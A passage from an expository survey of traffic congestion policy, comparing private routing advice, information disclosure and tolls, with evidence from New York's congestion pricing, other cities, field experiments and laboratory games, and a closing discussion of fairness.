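Drivers must also share the planner's view of how common incidents are. In *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, Hu and Ferguson (2026) study parallel roads with affine latencies and require recommendations that drivers will follow even if their beliefs differ from the planner's by up to a given amount. If the planner may recommend any traffic pattern, she can always meet this requirement by recommending each day's equilibrium routes, which no driver wants to leave,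 whatever their prior beliefs. On the incident-day roads, this is the same as telling everyone the truth, and it saves nothing.

The best average total rises less when private advice has to work for a narrower range of beliefs about the chance of an incident. It rises from 0.896 to 0.902 if the advice has to work for drivers who put that chance anywhere between 45% and 55%, and to 0.922 if the range is 30% to 70%. These beliefs don't matter under the toll with full disclosure, because drivers learn each morning which kind of day it is.

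### Reaching some of the drivers

Many drivers don't use an app or don't follow its advice. Suppose that only some drivers on the incident-day roads receive the planner's messages, while the others know her policy but not the state of the roads. The table gives the average total travel time.

| Share of drivers reached | Truth, no toll | Best private advice, no toll | Truth, toll of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
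| 25% | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| 50% | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.875 |
| 85% | 0.968 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.896 | 0.875 |

Without a toll, accurate information works best when half the drivers receive it. These drivers choose their road according to the day's conditions, and there are too few of them to fill the fast road on clear days. Their average trip falls to 52.5 minutes, while everyone else still averages an hour. The other drivers would therefore want the information too, but the saving would disappear once everyone had it.

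Private advice is more robust. It works almost as well when 15% of drivers never receive it. Those drivers always take the fast road, and the planner needs about that many there on incident days anyway to discourage the rest from disobeying the advice.

Zhu and Savla (2020), in *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation*, prove a general version of this contrast for parallel roads. They show that the lowest total travel time achievable with a certain class of private policies never rises as more drivers take part. They also give examples of public signals where total travel time rises if too many drivers receive the message.

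A city may care more about keeping traffic off certain streets than about total travel time. *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* considers a main road with occasional incidents and an alternative route on which the city wants to limit traffic. In the paper's example, incidents occur on 30% of days. Under the best policy, excess traffic on the alternative reaches its minimum once 13.3% of travellers receive the signal. The excess is then 18% lower than with no information and 47% lower than if everyone knew whether there was an incident.

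Average travel cost in this example is also lowest when 13.3% of travellers receive the signal. It then rises until the share reaches 25%, and stays level beyond that. At 13.3%, informed travellers' costs are 7% lower than those of the others. If anyone may sign up, people will keep joining until the share is at least 25% and the advantage has disappeared. To keep the lower average cost, the city would have to refuse information to people who want it.

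Simulations of real cities show a similar pattern for emissions. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) combines GPS data from Florence, Milan and Rome with route recommendations from leading providers. When few drivers follow the recommendations, carbon dioxide emissions fall. Beyond a threshold that depends on the city and the service, the benefit shrinks, disappears or reverses. If everyone follows them, the variety of routes falls by up to 14% and traffic concentrates on fewer roads.

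### Rival apps

Competition can also undermine private advice. On the incident-day roads, the best advice gives an average trip of 54 minutes. If a rival app told one driver truthfully whether there was an incident, she could take the fast road only on clear days and average 49 minutes. Every driver therefore has a reason to switch, but if they all did, trips would take an hour again. The toll with full disclosure avoids this problem because drivers already have any information a rival could offer.

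Competition between routing platforms wastes time even if drivers can't switch platforms. Wang and Anastasopoulos study platforms that each minimise the total travel time of their own fixed group of users. Each platform takes account of the delay its users cause one another but ignores the delay they cause everyone else.

Pigou's roads illustrate the size of this effect, assuming drivers follow every recommendation. A single platform would split drivers evenly between the roads, for a total travel time of 0.75. With n platforms of equal size, each sends users down the narrow road until the travel time there, plus the delay one more user would cause the platform's other users, equals an hour. The share of all drivers on the narrow road is then n/(n + 1). The total is 0.78 with two platforms and 0.92 with ten, so the outcome approaches that of selfish drivers as the market is divided among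 more platforms.

Drivers won't follow every recommendation, and Wang and Anastasopoulos account for this. In their calculations for a Braess network, total travel time can fall when drivers tolerate larger losses, but it can remain above both the system optimum and the time a single platform could achieve with the same drivers.

### How much toll the advice still needs

A planner who can give private advice may need only a small toll to reach the optimum. Suppose a share q of days has an incident. At the optimum, half the drivers hear "slow" on clear days and all of them hear it on incident days, so a driver who hears it believes that the day is clear with probability (1 − q)/(1 + q). The fast road would save her half an hour on a clear day and nothing on an incident day. She therefore obeys if the toll on the fast road is at least

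½ · (1 − q)/(1 + q).

If incidents never happen, the toll is worth Pigou's full half-hour. If an incident happens one day in ten, the toll is still worth about 25 minutes. Advocates of tolls therefore have a strong case wherever the same road is nearly always the better one, as is presumably common at rush hour.

If incidents happen every second day, a toll worth 10 minutes is enough. The revenue is only a third of the value of the time saved, so drivers as a group gain even if the city keeps the money. The planner no longer has to send anyone onto the fast road on incident days, so she has no reason to break her promise. If she raises the toll to 15 minutes, even drivers who think incidents happen on only one day in three will follow the advice.

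Private recommendations need no toll when the roads are equally good on average and each is sometimes the better one. In another example from Ferguson and colleagues, one road takes 1 + x hours, where x is its share of the traffic. The other takes x hours on half of all days and 2 + x on the rest. The average trip takes 1.5 hours, and neither a flat toll nor a public message can shorten it. Full information with a toll of 1/2 on the first road reduces it to 1.4375 hours. A condition that Ambrogio and colleagues proved for two roads implies that private recommendations can achieve the optimum of 1.375 hours without a toll.

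## What tolls, rewards and information have done to real drivers

Most of the theory assumes a fixed number of trips and predicts which roads drivers will take. Real tolls also affect whether people drive at all. Drivers passing through a tolled city centre can go round it, but a commuter who works there has to pay, travel at a cheaper hour, take the train or stay at home. City schemes therefore mostly show how readily people give up car trips. The cleanest tests of route choice come from laboratory experiments.

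### New York's toll

Vickrey first proposed pricing Manhattan's streets in the 1950s. On 5 January 2025, New York began to charge cars $9 a day to enter the part of Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays and between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekends. The toll is 75% lower at night, and the two highways along the edges of the zone are free. The price is expected to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031. Drivers who enter by certain bridges and tunnels that already had tolls get a partial credit. The scheme differs greatly from a marginal-cost toll, because the price stays the same throughout a 16-hour weekday peak, and a car that has paid can drive around all day.

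The most detailed study of the effects of New York's toll is *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026), which uses anonymised data from Google Maps trips. Speeds change with the season and the economy, so comparing New York before and after the toll could mislead. The researchers instead compared it with Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore. They identified the rises and falls in speed that those cities had in common, and used the months before the toll to estimate how closely New York followed each of these shared changes. From this they projected the speeds New York would have had without the toll. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and projected speeds.

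Weekday peak speeds in the zone rose 18% in the first two months, from 8.2 to 9.7 miles per hour, but traffic also sped up in most other cities that winter. Allowing for this, the first version of *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, published in March 2025, estimated that the toll itself raised speeds by 15%. The revised version of August 2026 lowers the estimate to 11%, with 15% in the first four months and 10% after that. Cook and colleagues think some drivers came back once they learned that the roads were faster. They don't expect the rest of the gain to disappear, as it can after a road-widening, because anyone who comes back still has to pay.

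An 11% increase from 8.2 miles per hour saves about 44 seconds per mile. The estimate's main weakness is that only one city introduced a toll, so it would include the effect of anything else that changed only in New York at the same time. This is less of a worry because speeds rose as soon as the toll began.

Official figures are less consistent. On the toll's first anniversary, the governor's office announced that 27 million fewer vehicles had entered the zone than it would have expected without the toll, a reduction of 11%. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), which uses counts from the toll cameras, found that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were a further 3.4% lower than in the same period of 2025. But the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds has fallen to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its open records, while the state's before-and-after figures show that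 speeds rose 4% in 2025.

All of these figures could be right, because they cover different vehicles and hours. A before-and-after comparison also can't show how slow the streets would have become without the toll. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* points to worsening gridlock in most American metropolitan areas and a surge of delivery trucks in Manhattan. Traffic can also slow down even when fewer vehicles enter. The number of vehicles entering central Manhattan has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, according to SparkyData, but taxis got slower through the 2010s. Cook and colleagues provide the best estimate so far of the toll's own effect, though the streets may still be as slow as they were before it.

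*Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) gives a much larger estimate, a 40% fall in traffic, by comparing streets inside the zone with others in Manhattan. This is hard to reconcile with the counts at the entrances. The method would also exaggerate the fall if some drivers moved from the zone to the comparison streets. The paper's conclusions allow for a true figure closer to 20%.

### Drivers who gain without paying

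Tolling only some roads can slow traffic on the free ones if drivers divert to them, or speed it up if people make fewer trips. Ninety per cent of economists surveyed before the launch expected congestion inside the zone to fall substantially, but most weren't sure what would happen just outside it.

Cook and colleagues calculated the share of drivers on each stretch of road who had been travelling to, from or through the zone before the toll. On roads where this share was at least 80%, such as the Lincoln and Holland Tunnels, speeds rose by 6.4%. On highways and main roads where the share was below 20%, speeds rose by 1–1.5%. They found little sign of a slowdown anywhere.

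Small improvements on so many roads add up. The table uses figures from the draft slides *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, which cover the period to June 2025. The net gain is the time saved, valued at $40 an hour, minus the tolls.

| Trips | Number per day | Average time saved | Average charge | Net gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars entering the zone | 274,000 | 2.8 minutes | $7.90 | −$1.7 million |
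| Other car trips | 27.3 million | 12 seconds | 0 | $3.6 million |
| Taxi and ride-hailing trips that pay the charge | 319,000 | 1.9 minutes | about $1 | $0.1 million |
| Other taxi and ride-hailing trips | 381,000 | 14 seconds | 0 | $0.06 million |

Nearly 90% of the time that car drivers saved was on trips that incurred no toll. The average driver entering the zone benefited overall only if she valued her time at more than $169 an hour, or $153 in a later version of the paper. For car drivers as a whole, the break-even value was about $21 an hour. These calculations exclude the toll revenue, which works out to about $2.2 million a day from cars alone.

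New York's toll benefits millions of drivers who never go near a toll camera, as well as whoever receives the revenue, whereas in Pigou's road example only the recipient of the revenue gains.

How much this is worth depends on whether 12 seconds matters to drivers, few of whom would notice it. Multiplying a tiny saving by 27 million trips is standard in cost-benefit analysis, and the slides leave out groups of trips whose change in speed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For drivers who pay the toll, the saving may be smaller than the table suggests. The revised paper finds that trips into the zone got only 3.7% faster, compared with 8% in the first version. On a trip of 36 minutes, the average before the toll, that saves about 1.3 minutes.

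Cook and colleagues attribute the size of the effects to the shape of the roads' latency functions. When a road is close to the steep part of its curve, removing a few cars makes the rest much faster. Traffic density fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but in the first version of the study speeds rose by over 5 miles per hour more on the bridge, which had been on a steeper part of its curve. A planner who knew these curves could predict where a higher toll would still help.

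### Fewer cars or different routes

Drivers do not seem to have responded mostly by going round the zone, which would have slowed the roads around it. The first version of the study found one exception, a 2.5% fall in speeds in the Bronx, but it disappeared with data to June 2025. Pollution also did not rise near the highways outside the zone, where planners had expected trucks to divert, according to a report by the city's health department described by Warren (2026) in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*.

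People don't seem to have stopped coming, either. Cook and colleagues found no detectable change in foot traffic in the zone or in spending at its shops and restaurants. If as many people arrive in fewer vehicles, some must have switched to public transport or shared a ride. Transit trips are up, although ridership was already recovering from the pandemic. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) allows for this by testing whether travel after the toll fell outside the range predicted from earlier patterns, and still finds gains for transit.

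Few drivers changed the time they travelled in response to New York's toll. Pandit (2025), in *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing*, looked for jumps in activity at each moment when the price changes. There was a 5.75% shift at 5 a.m. on weekdays, when the night rate ends, but none at 9 p.m. or on weekends. This is what one would expect from a peak price that lasts 16 hours, since few commuters can get to work before 5 a.m. New York's toll doesn't vary within the rush hour, whereas in Vickrey's bottleneck model the whole benefit comes from that variation.

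New York's gains therefore come mainly from fewer cars, and little, if at all, from spreading the same cars better over the roads. The toll's success provides little evidence about whether marginal-cost tolls on individual links would bring drivers to the system optimum.

### Ambulances and air quality

Faster streets also help people who aren't commuting. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, studied about 1.6 million ambulance incidents and found that total travel times in the zone fell by 63–70 seconds, or 5–6%.

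Chikish and colleagues looked at ambulance incidents close to 60th Street, where the zone begins. Streets just north and just south of it are much alike and have the same hospitals nearby. If the difference between the two sides changes abruptly at the boundary when the toll starts, the toll is the likely cause. Comparing all ambulances inside and outside the zone would have been misleading, because the fire department had meanwhile ordered crews to take patients to the nearest hospital. This would have changed journey times in some neighbourhoods more than others, even without a toll. Car traffic near the boundary fell by about 21%, with little sign that it had moved to neighbouring streets.

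This method estimates the effect near 60th Street, and Fortune (2026) notes that the main results depend on that part of the sample. The effect could be larger or smaller at the southern end of the island. Gothamist quotes the president of the ambulance workers' union, who says that crews aren't seeing that improvement and that response times keep slowly rising. As with the taxi speeds, the union's account and the study's finding could both be true, since the study estimates how much slower ambulances would have been without the toll.

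The evidence on air quality is weaker. Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect on fine particles, and the health department found that pollution in the first year held steady or fell slightly, in line with a trend of nearly two decades. An earlier study, reported in *Congestion pricing is working in New York City* (Harvey, 2025), found cleaner air both in the zone and across the metropolitan area. The more cautious findings seem more plausible, because an 11% fall in vehicle entries is unlikely to greatly improve the air across a whole region.

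### What taxis pay

Ostrovsky and Yang argue in *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing* (2025) that the toll falls on the wrong vehicles. A commuter pays $9 to drive in and home again, or $4.50 a trip. A taxi passenger pays $0.75 a trip, and a passenger using an app such as Uber pays $1.50.

The city got these amounts by dividing the daily car toll by the average number of trips a vehicle makes in the zone each day, which is 12 for taxis and 6 for app-based cars. Each vehicle thus pays about as much per day as a commuter's car. But the commuter's car spends most of the day parked, while the taxi drives around and delays other people. A marginal-cost toll would charge for that delay, so a taxi trip should cost at least as much as a commuter's trip of the same length. Ostrovsky and Yang would add a charge for the time taxis spend driving empty, which they put at about half. Delivery vans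 get an even better deal, because a van that enters before 5 a.m. pays the night rate and can then make deliveries all day.

This matters because private cars account for only 35% of traffic in the zone, while taxis and app-based cars account for 52%, according to the board that recommended the toll. Ostrovsky and Yang hired people to film traffic on their phones at two locations before and after the launch. Private cars made up a much smaller share of traffic inside the zone than on the bridges and tunnels, and the toll reduced their numbers more than those of other vehicles. Travel times also improved less, and less consistently, inside the zone.

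They conclude that the toll is likely to be fairly ineffective within the zone, which now looks too pessimistic given the 11% increase in speeds there. But the later counts fit their account of who responds. Between 2025 and 2026, weekday entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while those by taxis and app-based cars rose by 2% and now make up more than a third of the total. Taxi passengers also got good value, saving nearly two minutes for about a dollar.

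State law forbids charging a passenger car more than once a day for entering the zone. Ostrovsky and Yang would therefore keep the daily toll for private cars and charge commercial vehicles by the trip or, better, by the mile, only at busy times. Taxis and delivery companies already track their vehicles, so this would need little new equipment. It would probably ease traffic inside the zone more than another increase in the toll on private cars would.

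### London, Stockholm and Singapore

Singapore introduced the first large congestion pricing scheme in 1975. Drivers bought a licence to enter the centre in the morning, and traffic there fell by about 76% during the restricted hours, according to *Congestion pricing reduces traffic and congestion*, an advocacy group's summary of the research. Much of the congestion moved to other times and streets. Since 1998, Singapore has charged drivers electronically each time they pass a control point, and the price varies by place and time. The authorities review prices every quarter and adjust them to keep traffic within a target range of speeds, which is close to the method Vickrey recommended. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, has proposed tolls for New York that would also vary with congestion to achieve target speeds.

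London has charged drivers to enter its centre since 2003. The charge was £5 at first and rose to £18 in January 2026. Initially, the number of vehicles entering fell by 18% and congestion by about 30%. But in 2024, when the charge was £15, the navigation company TomTom ranked London as the most congested of 387 cities. Ostrovsky and Yang attribute this partly to taxis paying nothing and app-based cars paying only once a day. They accept that traffic might have been even worse without the charge.

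Stockholm tested its congestion charge for seven months in 2006, then reintroduced it permanently in 2007. Traffic across the cordon fell by 20–22%. This is roughly twice the official figure for New York, but the cities differ too much for the comparison to show which toll is better designed.

Tolls also affected traffic on free roads differently from city to city. The first version of Cook and colleagues' paper cites research showing that London's charge reduced traffic on free roads leading into the centre, as New York's did. In Milan, however, traffic increased on free roads that drivers could use to avoid the tolled area. A toll's effect on surrounding roads probably depends on how many drivers were only passing through the tolled area.

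### Charging commuters one at a time

City schemes show what happens to traffic but not much about why individual drivers respond as they do. Researchers can learn more by charging a sample of volunteers and tracking each one.

The economist Gabriel Kreindler tested road charges on about 500 commuters in Bangalore, in an experiment published in 2024. A phone app recorded their trips. They received an account with some money in it, lost part of it when they drove at peak times or through a particular area, and kept the rest. This gave them the same incentives as a toll with a fixed refund. The area charge made people choose between paying and taking a detour, which revealed how they valued their time. The peak charge revealed how much they minded leaving earlier or later.

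Commuters placed a high value on their time and were moderately inflexible about when they travelled. Kreindler combined these results with measurements of how traffic affects speed in the city, and simulated the best possible peak charges for everyone. In the simulation, travel times fell only a little, and commuters gained very little once he allowed for the inconvenience of changing their schedules.

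The main reason is that delay in Bangalore rises in a straight line with traffic, and not very steeply. Suppose that 100 cars are on a road at the peak and 80 an hour later, and that a trip takes 20 + x/10 minutes with x cars. The peak trip takes 30 minutes. A driver who moves to the later hour saves the other peak drivers a total of about 10 minutes but adds a total of about 8 for the later drivers, so the net saving to other people is 2 minutes. Now suppose that the trip takes 20 + 10·(x/100)⁴ minutes instead. The peak trip still takes 30 minutes, but the same move saves the other peak drivers about 40 minutes and adds about 16 for the later drivers, for a net saving of 24. A toll that moves drivers out of the peak can therefore save much more time on the second road.

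A very congested city may therefore have little to gain from spreading its rush hour. The large gains in Vickrey's model depend on a bottleneck with a fixed capacity, and Bangalore's roads don't seem to behave like one. Kreindler's result is consistent with the findings from New York, where the roads that improved most were on steep parts of their curves and the toll worked mainly by reducing the number of cars.

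In Switzerland, Beat Hintermann and colleagues tested a charge on all kinds of travel. They tracked about 3,700 people through their phones for eight weeks. After four weeks, they gave one group a budget and deducted the costs that each person's trips imposed on others through congestion, pollution and health effects. A second group received only information about these costs, and a third received neither. The charge reduced these costs by about 5%, mostly because people drove less and used other means of transport more, and partly because they travelled at different times. Information alone had no clear effect. This result doesn't count against information design, because the information in the study appealed to people's concern for others, whereas information design relies on drivers' own interest in a quick trip.

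Both experiments measure how people respond while the traffic around them stays the same, since a few hundred or a few thousand people are too few to noticeably change a city's traffic. If everyone faced the charge, the roads would get faster and some drivers would return. Kreindler had to simulate this response, but it happened in New York, where it may explain why the effect on speeds fell from 15% to 10%.

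### Paying drivers to avoid the rush hour

The best-known test of rewards was *Spitsmijden* ("peak avoidance"), held in the Netherlands in 2006. For ten weeks, 340 motorists who regularly drove from Zoetermeer to The Hague could earn €3 to €7, or credit towards keeping a smartphone, for each morning they stayed off the road at rush hour. Their rush-hour trips fell by roughly half. Most drove earlier or later instead, and relatively few switched to public transport. When the payments stopped, most went back to their old habits.

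The relapse suggests that the money changed their behaviour, and that a city would have to keep paying. A toll also has to continue, but it keeps bringing in money.

The response is impressive, but it probably overstates what a general scheme would achieve. The participants were volunteers, and people who can easily travel at another time have the most reason to volunteer. The organisers also had to find out how often each person normally drove at rush hour, to avoid paying people to give up trips they would never have made. In a permanent scheme, drivers could inflate that number by driving more at rush hour before they enrolled. And if thousands of drivers stopped driving at eight o'clock, others with no claim to a payment would take their place, an effect that a trial with 340 people is too small to reveal.

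### Information in the laboratory

Real drivers respond to information about travel times. *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information* (2020) describes an experiment on real roads in which participants repeatedly chose between two routes for each of five trips. Information about past travel times made their choices about 10% more rational by the study's measure, and made them less likely to stick to a route out of habit. But this information served each driver's own interest, so the experiment does not show whether people would follow an app that sent them on a slower route to relieve congestion.

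The clearest evidence on how information affects everyone's travel time comes from laboratories. *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014) reports an experiment in which travel conditions on two congestible routes varied unpredictably. Telling participants the conditions before they chose a route raised their travel costs, as theory had predicted for that case. Participants who switched routes more often earned less.

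In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, Noussair and Qiao (2026) had groups of six people repeatedly choose between two routes. None, half or all of each group received information about past congestion, such as an app might provide. Informing everyone made the outcome worse at first, but after people had adjusted, informing half or all of them worked better than informing nobody.

Selfish routing can't explain the early losses. The payoffs in the online appendices imply that one route costs as many units as there are people on it, and the other twice as many. In equilibrium, four people take the first route and two take the second, each at a cost of 4. This split also minimizes total cost, so waste can arise only when people fail to reach it. When all six people can see which route was better last time, too many switch to it at once. When only half can see this, fewer overreact, but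 the uninformed people can't tell how much better the other route would have been.

Noussair and Qiao simulated this with a model of how people learn. With responsiveness set to its best level in each case, the average cost over 40 rounds was 4.59 with nobody informed, 4.09 with half informed and 4.12 with everyone informed. People who react very strongly to the latest news do worse, which again suggests that an app could help by not sending everyone the same news at the same time. The experiment didn't test such a design, because everyone who was informed got the truth.

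### A tax and private advice in the same game

Tolls work well in laboratory experiments where participants only have to choose a route. In *A Route Choice Experiment With an Efficient Toll*, participants chose between two roads like those in Pigou's example. The toll that should in theory minimise travel costs came very close to doing so.

Lu (2025), in *Persuade or Price?*, tested both a tax and private recommendations in the same game, and describes the experiment as the first to do so. The game is a five-person version of Das, Kamenica and Mirka's model. The first option represents a road that may be under construction. It pays 30 points in the good state and 10 in the bad one, and the states are equally likely. The second option represents a road that gets congested, and pays 30 − 5X points to each of the X people who choose it. The group does best if nobody takes the congested option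 in the good state and two people take it in the bad state.

All 170 participants were students, and they first played ten rounds without any intervention. For the next ten rounds, half paid a tax of 5 points for choosing the congested option, while the other half received private recommendations instead. In the good state, the computer recommended the first option to everyone. In the bad state, it recommended the congested option to two people chosen at random and the first option to the other three.

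The table shows the average number of people who chose the congested option. The last column follows from the payoff rules and Lu's reported averages and standard deviations. It counts good and bad rounds equally and treats the tax as a transfer.

| Treatment | Good state | Bad state | Average points per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 1.85 | 2.00 | 95.9 |
| With the tax | 1.33 | 1.38 | 100.8 |
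| Before the advice | 1.90 | 1.73 | 95.2 |
| With the advice | 1.28 | 2.49 | 100.6 |
| Best possible | 0 | 2 | 110 |

Lu concludes that the tax improved welfare while the advice reduced it, but the figures in the last column don't support such a sharp contrast. In the good state, advice improved results by about as much as the tax did. In the bad state, Lu stresses, advice raised congestion to well above the best level of two, but this barely worsened the groups' results, because before the advice they had often fallen short of two. Overall, the two methods did equally well. Advice achieved a little over a third of the gain possible with perfect obedience, and the tax achieved a little over half of its own potential gain, which is smaller because a constant tax is the same in both states.

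The participants themselves did better with advice than with the tax. The tax took nearly 7 points a round from each group, with no refund, and left it with about 94 points, slightly fewer than before.

About 75% of participants followed the advice. Those who heard "congested option" knew that the state was bad, and 81% of them obeyed. Those who heard "first option" could expect 22.5 points from obeying. If everyone else obeyed, disobeying would bring 21.25 points on average, so the obedience constraint held narrowly. Around 27% of them disobeyed. Lu sees them as shrewd gamblers who counted on others to obey. But given how others actually behaved, disobeying brought only about 18 points on average, because so many people tried it. It looks more like a mistake, which people might learn to avoid with more than ten rounds of practice.

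Lu also finds it striking that, before any intervention, people chose the congested option equally often in both states, and infers that they ignored what they knew about the state. The paper is inconsistent about whether they knew the state when they chose. According to one passage, it appeared on their screens before each choice, but according to another, it was hidden until the end of the round. If it was hidden, they could not have ignored it, and their average of 1.87 is close to the equilibrium prediction of two.

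No student played under both the tax and the advice, so the experiment can't show whether people who resist one would accept the other. The experiment also didn't test the policy that works best on the incident-day roads, telling everyone the truth and charging a toll. In Lu's game, announcing the state and charging 8 points for the congested option would make the best outcome an equilibrium in both states. In the bad state, two people would take that option and earn 12 points each after paying the toll. A third would earn 7 by joining them and 10 by staying away.

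## Fairness, consent and manipulation

Tolls and private messages can save similar amounts of time, as they did in Lu's experiment, but both can be unfair. Tolls favour drivers with money, and private messages work only because the planner withholds information from the drivers who read them. Both methods have defenders, but the strength of their case depends on details such as who gets the toll revenue and who knows the rule behind the messages.

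### Income and urgency

The usual argument for tolls, that the drivers who pay gain the most from a fast trip, holds only if a dollar means about the same to everyone. In the karma example, an $18 toll gave the narrow road to Beth every day and never to Ana. Suppose Ana earns $20 an hour and Beth earns $80. One morning Ana is late for a job interview and would pay up to $15, or 45 minutes' wages, to save half an hour. Beth is on her way to the gym and would pay up to $20, or 15 minutes' wages, so she gets the road.

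Relative to their wages, Ana's trip is three times as urgent as Beth's. An economist could answer that Beth gains $20 where Ana would gain $15, so Beth could compensate Ana and still come out ahead, but that answer is weak if nobody compensates Ana.

A better reply is that drivers on a free road still lose time in queues. Ana, whose employer docks her wages for lateness, may be less able to spare that time than Beth. Suppose an $8 toll removes a 24-minute queue. On an ordinary day the 24 minutes are worth $16 to Beth and only $4 to Ana, so Beth gains and Ana loses. On an urgent day they are worth $12 to Ana, so she gains too. If the city shares out the revenue equally, Ana gets her $8 back and gains every day.

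The fairness of a toll also depends on who drives into the tolled zone. Westling (2023), in *Congestion pricing impacts people differently depending on their income*, describes MIT research estimating that the top 40% of earners provided 60% of the revenue from London's charge, or 2.25 times as much per head as everyone else. On this estimate, the charge falls mostly on people who can afford it, but it may still be regressive. If the top 40% earn more than 2.25 times as much per head as the rest, which seems likely, the charge takes a larger share of income from the rest. Group averages also don't show the burden on individual low earners, such as a cleaner who has to drive into the zone.

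### New York by neighbourhood income

New York halves the toll for low-income residents after their first ten trips in a month. With the discount, a driver who enters on 21 days that month pays $139.50 instead of $189, which is still seven hours' work at Ana's wage.

Drivers from rich and poor neighbourhoods got about the same increase in speed. In the first version of their study, Cook and colleagues divided the metropolitan area into fifths by household income, from a typical $44,500 in the poorest fifth to $182,000 in the richest. Trips into the zone got 8–9% faster from every fifth. In the later version, the average gain for these trips is much smaller. A poorer driver will usually benefit less from the same increase in speed, because she pays the same toll but puts a lower money value on the minutes she saves.

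The evidence about people who stopped coming is more worrying. Joseph, Gibbs and colleagues (2026), in *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities*, used phone data to count visits to shops, restaurants and other places in the zone. They found no significant change in the total, but visits from the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods fell by 4.3%, while visits from the richer half didn't change. Visits to grocery shops fell by 7.9% and other shopping visits by 8.5%, perhaps because people find it hard to carry shopping home on the subway.

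The 4.3% fall covers visits by every means of transport. If one in five of those visits had been by car, and the toll affected only those, car visits would have fallen by more than a fifth. This is roughly what we would expect from the example of Ana and Beth.

The estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. Joseph and colleagues compared the zone with neighbourhoods that had few travel links to it, because nearby places may gain the visits the zone loses. With a comparison group 5 to 15 kilometres away, the same data show a 6.5% fall in all visits to Manhattan.

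Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes*, found almost the opposite pattern by income, with trips falling more in richer neighbourhoods. But many of these neighbourhoods are in or near the zone, where trips fell most, so the pattern may reflect location rather than income. Li, Zhuang and colleagues also estimate that trips in the zone fell by nearly 10% up to April 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Joseph and colleagues' finding that total visits held steady. Some low-income visitors probably gave up trips because of the toll, but the size of the loss is very uncertain.

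The city could afford to make up for such losses. Ren, Ji and Chow (2025), in *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing*, estimate that poorer access costs travellers about $240 million a year. They find the losses concentrated in Upper Manhattan, Brooklyn and Hudson County, New Jersey, particularly among people who can't easily switch to public transport or go somewhere else. Cutting the average wait for a train or bus by about half a minute would compensate New York City residents as a whole, as would $136 million a year in cheaper fares. Making every group and county better off would take both a cut of one to two minutes in waiting and $100–300 million a year.

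The toll raised $500 million for trains and buses in 2025 (Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*), about twice the estimated loss. But the city's transit agency uses the money to back bonds for construction, so the benefits come slowly and go to people who ride the trains. A driver from Hudson County who has stopped coming to Manhattan gets little from subway improvements.

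A toll can seem unfair even to someone who holds no view about redistribution between rich and poor. Ostrovsky and Yang point out that, because New York's charge for taxis is low, a nurse who drives to work from Queens pays six times as much per trip as a business traveller who takes a taxi from the airport.

### Paid priority beside a free lane

Some planners try to avoid the problem by making payment optional. Several American states have express lanes that drivers can pay to enter, next to free lanes. Elokda and colleagues note that these lanes have met less opposition than tolls on a whole road or city, because nobody has to pay, although critics still call them "Lexus lanes". But the free lanes may get slower if the express lanes take up space that everyone used to share.

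*Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (Li, Skopalik and Uetz, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which drivers on every link can pay a fee to go ahead of those who don't. It presents this scheme as a voluntary alternative to compulsory tolls. If delay rises linearly with traffic, and the fee on each link equals the delay that one more driver causes others at the system optimum, traffic reaches that optimum. A single fee for all links can fail completely, leaving a price of anarchy as high as 4/3.

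On Pigou's roads, though, the choice is hardly voluntary. The right priority fee on the narrow road is worth half an hour. At equilibrium half the drivers take that road, and all of them pay. A driver who refused would wait behind all the others, and her trip would take an hour, the same as on the wide road. Nobody uses the free service, and the fee works just like a toll.

All drivers in the model trade money for time at the same rate, so the model doesn't account for differences in income. Suppose that Ana, Beth and others like them have only the narrow road, where the average trip takes an hour, and the planner sells priority for $35. Going first saves an hour compared with going last. That hour is worth at least $40 to Beth's half of the drivers and at most $30 to Ana's half, so Beth's half always pay and Ana's half never do. Beth's trip falls to 30 minutes, and Ana's rises to 90.

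Total travel time doesn't change, since there is no other road to move to. On an ordinary day even Beth is worse off, because she pays $35 to save half an hour she values at $20. She pays mainly to avoid being one of the drivers who wait. Paid priority is therefore much easier to defend where it improves the traffic pattern than where it only reorders the queue.

### Advice that sends some drivers the slow way

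A planner who steers drivers with information treats them unequally, even though no money changes hands. Under the best private advice for the incident-day roads, the planner sends 15% of drivers down the fast road even when it has an incident. Their trips take 69 minutes, nine more than on the slow road. The planner does this only to keep the advice credible for everyone else.

Ambrogio and colleagues call a policy fair if any two drivers with the same origin and destination have the same chance of getting each message, whatever the state of the roads. They also show how to achieve this while sending exactly the right share of drivers on each road. With the drivers spaced evenly around an imaginary circle, the planner spins a pointer each morning, counts clockwise from where it stops until she has enough drivers for the fast road, and tells the rest to take the slow one.

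Fair odds are mostly fair to regular commuters because their trip times even out. Somebody who drives on 250 mornings a year will get the 69-minute trip on about 18 of them. If the planner spins the pointer again each day, the commuter's average over the year will nearly always be within a minute and a half of the overall average of 54 minutes. A planner could reach the same total travel time by giving the same people the bad trips every day, but those drivers would have good reason to complain.

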